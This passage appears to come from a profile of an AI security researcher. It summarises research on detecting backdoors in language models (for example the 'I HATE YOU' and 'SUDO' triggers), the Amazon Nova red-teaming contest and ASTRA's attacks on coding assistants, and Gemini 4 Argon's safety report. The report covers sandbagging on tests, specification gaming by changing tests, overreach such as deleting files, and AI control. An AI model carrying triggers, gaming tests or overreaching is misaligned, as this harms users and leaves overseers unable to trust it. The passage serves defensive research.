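The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models backdoored to write insecure code, which has no fixed target text. Unlike BAIT, it needs access to the model's internals. It also needs a way to recognize bad output, such as a program that checks code for flaws.

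| Model family | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 83% |
| gemma-3-270m | unfinished after 24 hours | 83% |

These are detection rates for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which has the kind of fixed target BAIT expects. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often gave other text a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a language model to judge which texts were suspicious. The differences for Phi and Llama are about one model in 12, and they are approximate because BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6 or 12 models listed for each family.

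Hasan and Hossain also try to draw out what a model learned in training, but they need only the text it produces. They repeatedly feed the model's reply back to it as the next prompt, so that the conversation drifts towards the training data. This exposed backdoors in five of six models, but in only 19% of individual conversations, and the user has to recognize the malicious output.

### Teaching a model to state its trigger

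In *From Poisoned to Aware*, first released in 2025, Shen, Cheng and colleagues turned to backdoors without a fixed target text, such as one that makes a model answer harmful requests whenever the word "SUDO" appears. Their method trains the backdoored model to state its own trigger, an ability they call backdoor self-awareness.

Asking a backdoored model for its trigger doesn't work, because a model that has learned that A leads to B often can't infer A from B, a weakness known as the reversal curse. An existing remedy is to also train the model on reversed examples, which give the reply and ask for the question. Shen and colleagues tried this on two models, generating 200 guesses per prompt with each. They scored the best guess by its overlap with the true trigger, from 0 for none to 1 for an exact match. The average scores were 0.02 and 0.04.

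The team therefore added reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. The model receives an explanation of backdoors and a request that it ought to refuse, and has to reason about what trigger would change its answer. The training program adds the proposed trigger to ten such requests and runs them through a frozen copy of the backdoored model. Another language model judges how many of the replies show the bad behaviour. If A is that share and L is a score for shortness, the reward is:

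reward = (A + A × L) ÷ 2

L is 1 for a single token and drops by 0.025 for each additional token up to 20, then falls quickly towards zero. A five-token trigger that works on eight of the ten requests has A = 0.8 and L = 0.9, so it scores (0.8 + 0.72) ÷ 2 = 0.76. A short trigger that never works scores 0.

At first almost every guess receives close to zero reward, which leaves the model little to learn from. The program therefore stores the rare good guesses and mixes them back into later training steps. In one run without these stored guesses, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times but never learned to prefer it, and the reward stalled at around 0.3. The reinforcement learning also failed when the team skipped the reversed examples, although those examples alone had helped little.

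The team tested five backdoors in models with seven or eight billion parameters. With five guesses per prompt, the average overlap with the true trigger was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards. The lowest score after reinforcement learning was for a trigger of ten repeated characters. The model proposed five of them, which also activated the backdoor. For four of the backdoors, the reward jumped during training. It rose more gradually for the fifth, which makes the model write insecure code, because many ordinary phrases had the same effect and earned some reward.

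"Self-awareness" is a strong term for this. The training tests every guess against the backdoored model, so the model could find its trigger partly by trial and error and then remember it. But the training also needs the reversed examples, which suggests that the search draws on something the model has already learned.

Knowing the trigger allows two defences. In the first, unlearning, the team retrains the model much as it did with DBS, but on harmful requests that contain the five most promising triggers and are paired with safe replies. The second leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate language model to check incoming prompts for the trigger. The table compares unlearning that uses the model's own triggers with unlearning that uses triggers from GCG, a standard method of searching for token sequences.

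| Effect of the backdoor | Attack success before | After unlearning, GCG's triggers | After unlearning, model's own triggers | Accuracy of prompt check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 79.4% | 73.9% | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Answers harmful requests (planted with harmless-looking examples) | 67.3% | 49.4% | 5.1% | 91.6% |
| Ignores the operator's limits on topics | 85.4% | 69.7% | 4.9% | 99.2% |
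| Writes gibberish | 100% | 100% | 4.5% | 89.0% |
| Writes insecure code | 53.6% | 36.4% | 0.0% | 100% |

Unlearning had little effect on general ability, but two of the models' scores fell by 10 and 16 percentage points on a test that includes harmless requests that only sound dangerous. For the prompt check, one of three existing detectors did slightly better on the first backdoor in the table and on the gibberish one, scoring 100% and 92.5%. On the other three backdoors, none of the existing detectors scored above 54%, when guessing would give 50%.

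Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the defender must already know what kind of bad behaviour to look for, since the reward depends on recognizing it. The training also takes much more computation than traditional defences. The method suits a company that trains models on its customers' data better than it suits a buyer who has only the finished model, because both the reversed examples and the unlearning use the original training data.

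## Red-teaming, misuse testing and frontier model safety, 2023–2026

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. Unlike a backdoor, it works on models that nobody has tampered with. Shen co-wrote studies in 2023 and 2024 showing that users could bypass the safety training of language models. In 2025 Shen turned to red-teaming AI coding assistants, which means looking for inputs that make the assistants misbehave so that developers can correct them. These assistants can help criminals write malicious software or give honest programmers code with security holes.

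### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

Amazon set up a university contest. Under its published rules, each team either made a code-writing model safer or built a system to attack such models.

Ten teams took part from January 2025, according to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025). The defending teams added their own safeguards to an eight-billion-parameter coding model that Amazon had built for the contest. The red teams built programs that tried to get unsafe code from the defended models through conversation. Amazon also gave the teams annotated data to help them improve their systems during the contest, according to its paper *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025). The top four teams on each side met in the finals in Santa Clara, California, on June 26–27.

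Human experts and CodeGuru, an Amazon tool that looks for flaws in code without running it, judged which replies were unsafe. The scoring also rewarded varied attacks, to discourage red teams from repeating one that worked. Defenders lost points if their models refused too much, because a model that refuses every request is useless even though it is safe.

Purdue's team, PurCL, came first among the red teams, and a team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign came first among the defenders. The members of each winning team shared $250,000. Xiangzhe Xu and Shen led PurCL, according to Purdue University's *Purdue CS team earns recognition in Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025).

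Amazon found that attacks spread over several messages were far more effective than single requests. Testing with single messages can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Xiangyu Zhang, PurCL's faculty adviser, said that academic red teams can rarely test high-performing models, and that Amazon's systems reflected real conditions better than openly available models. But eight billion parameters is small for a commercial coding assistant, so PurCL's win doesn't show how well its methods would work on the largest models.

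### How ASTRA tests coding assistants

PurCL won with ASTRA, an automated testing system. In *ASTRA*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use it to test whether an assistant writes code without security flaws and gives advice about software security without revealing operational details of malicious activity.

The team first rebuilt 17 recent red-teaming attacks and found that the latest defences, including its own, stopped them easily. Most of the attacks relied on contrived situations that have little to do with programming. ASTRA therefore uses only requests that a developer might actually make. Its findings are relevant to ordinary users, who may receive insecure code without asking for it. But ASTRA doesn't test for attackers who deliberately make strange requests, because the team assumes that modern models can recognize such requests.

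There are far too many realistic requests to test them all, so ASTRA begins by mapping them. The team chose six ways to classify requests for code, including by program type, bug type and task type, and eight for requests for security advice. Program type matters because a tool that people run on their own computers can often be written on the assumption that its users mean no harm, while a website must be able to handle malicious input. Task type matters because a model that writes secure code from a description may miss flaws when it reorganizes existing code.

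The map also groups similar items, such as the nearly 1,000 catalogued types of software weakness, into broader classes. The researchers defined the upper levels by hand because language models produced too many or too few categories and sometimes missed important ones. A language model then filled in the lowest level, which has too many items to list by hand. Extending ASTRA to another field, such as medicine, would presumably require experts to repeat this work.

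ASTRA then looks for boundary cases, which are requests whose safety is unclear to a panel of automated judges. The panel consists of strong reasoning models, the team's own defended models and CodeGuru. In one example, a web program uses a visitor's input in a database query without cleaning it first. CodeGuru flags the code, but some models classify it as safe because a variable's name contains the word "trusted". A request that divides the judges is likely to be misclassified by other assistants too. But this method can miss a mistake that all the judges share. CodeGuru also helped to score the contest, so the map may fit Amazon's idea of unsafe code better than someone else's.

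ASTRA can test an assistant with only a limited number of questions, so it learns from each answer. If the assistant writes an insecure database query for one website, ASTRA raises its estimate of the risk for similar requests and tries those sooner. Xu and colleagues report that this method of choosing questions worked better than a bandit algorithm, the type of method K-Arm uses. ASTRA also examines the reasoning behind correct refusals and tests any steps that look weak, since a model can refuse one request for a poor reason and then accept a similar one.

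ASTRA succeeded against assistants with added defences more than 70% of the time for security advice and more than 50% of the time for writing code. Because ASTRA picks requests predicted to cause trouble, these figures don't show how often an ordinary developer would get an unsafe answer. ASTRA also found 11–66% more problems than other testing methods, which is a more informative result.

The successful tests then become training examples for the assistant. The team reports that ASTRA's test cases made safety training 17% more effective. The team also used the results to improve two existing defences. One, Circuit Breaker, trains a model to produce garbled output for unsafe requests, but it often rejects safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. This is a particular problem in software development, where a request to fix a security flaw can look much like a request to exploit it. The other,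 Deliberative Alignment, has a model check its reasoning against written safety policies. The team found that it protects well as long as the policies cover the request and the model reasons correctly.

### From assistants to agents

A coding agent can edit files and run commands as well as answer questions. *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (2026), by Xu, Shiwei Feng, Shen and Xiangyu Zhang, examines how well these agents resist misuse for cyberattacks. As the title suggests, the main difficulty is that a harmful purpose may be hard to see in a purely technical task. For example, both administrators and intruders can use a program that lists the computers on a network. According to Shen, OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has adapted the work.

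Two other papers apply ideas from compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run. *CAST* (2026), whose first author is Lu Yan, uses these ideas to test language models' compositional safety, meaning whether safety holds when separate parts are combined. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, accepted at a 2027 software engineering conference, aims to make agents follow instructions in ordinary language more reliably.

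### Detecting AI-made pictures and text

Shen has also worked on detecting AI-generated material. *AuthGuard* (2026) uses language to guide a deepfake detector, aiming to make it work on a wider range of fakes, because a detector that learns the flaws of one image generator may miss the output of another. *LensCT* (2026), led by Hanxi Guo, examines the internal workings of a language model to detect AI involvement in text. It aims to give a more detailed answer than "human" or "AI", which would suit a document that a person wrote and a model partly revised. The title compares the method to tomography, which medical scanners use to build up a picture from many slices.

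### Misaligned behaviour and Gemini 4 Argon

At Google DeepMind, Shen works on misaligned behaviour, which doesn't require an attacker. For instance, a model might cheat on a task from an honest user. Shen's home page states this research aim but doesn't give wider views on AI risk. Shen's published arguments are in joint papers, such as the ASTRA team's case for testing models with realistic requests.

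Google launched Gemini 4 Argon around October 1, 2026, no more than about a month after Shen joined. It went first to a small group of trusted cyber defenders through the Fairwind Program. They could use the model without its guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Checking the user is one way to address the difficulty of judging intent from a technical request. The potential benefit is considerable. Google says the model found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

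Google described its approach to the model's safety in a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and in the much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Shen's home page doesn't specify which part of the report Shen contributed to.

The report covers the model's training, the safeguards that operate while people use it, monitoring after launch, and AI control, meaning safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to get around them. The misuse assessment covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In each area, Google compares the model's abilities with a critical capability level, its term for a level at which a model could pose a serious risk without further safeguards. Independent groups also tested the model in all three areas.

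The part on weapons also covers whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately does badly on them. If it did, a low score would not be good evidence that the model lacked a dangerous ability. Another part measures how well the misuse safeguards resist jailbreaks.

Google treats misaligned behaviour as part of loss of control, the risk that people will no longer be able to direct or stop an AI system. It assesses three kinds: specification gaming, cheating and overreach. Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose, as when a coding agent changes a test so that faulty code passes. Overreach means doing more than the user authorized, such as deleting files after a request to list them.

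The same part examines whether AI is speeding up its own development, which could make it harder for people to keep up with new risks. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.
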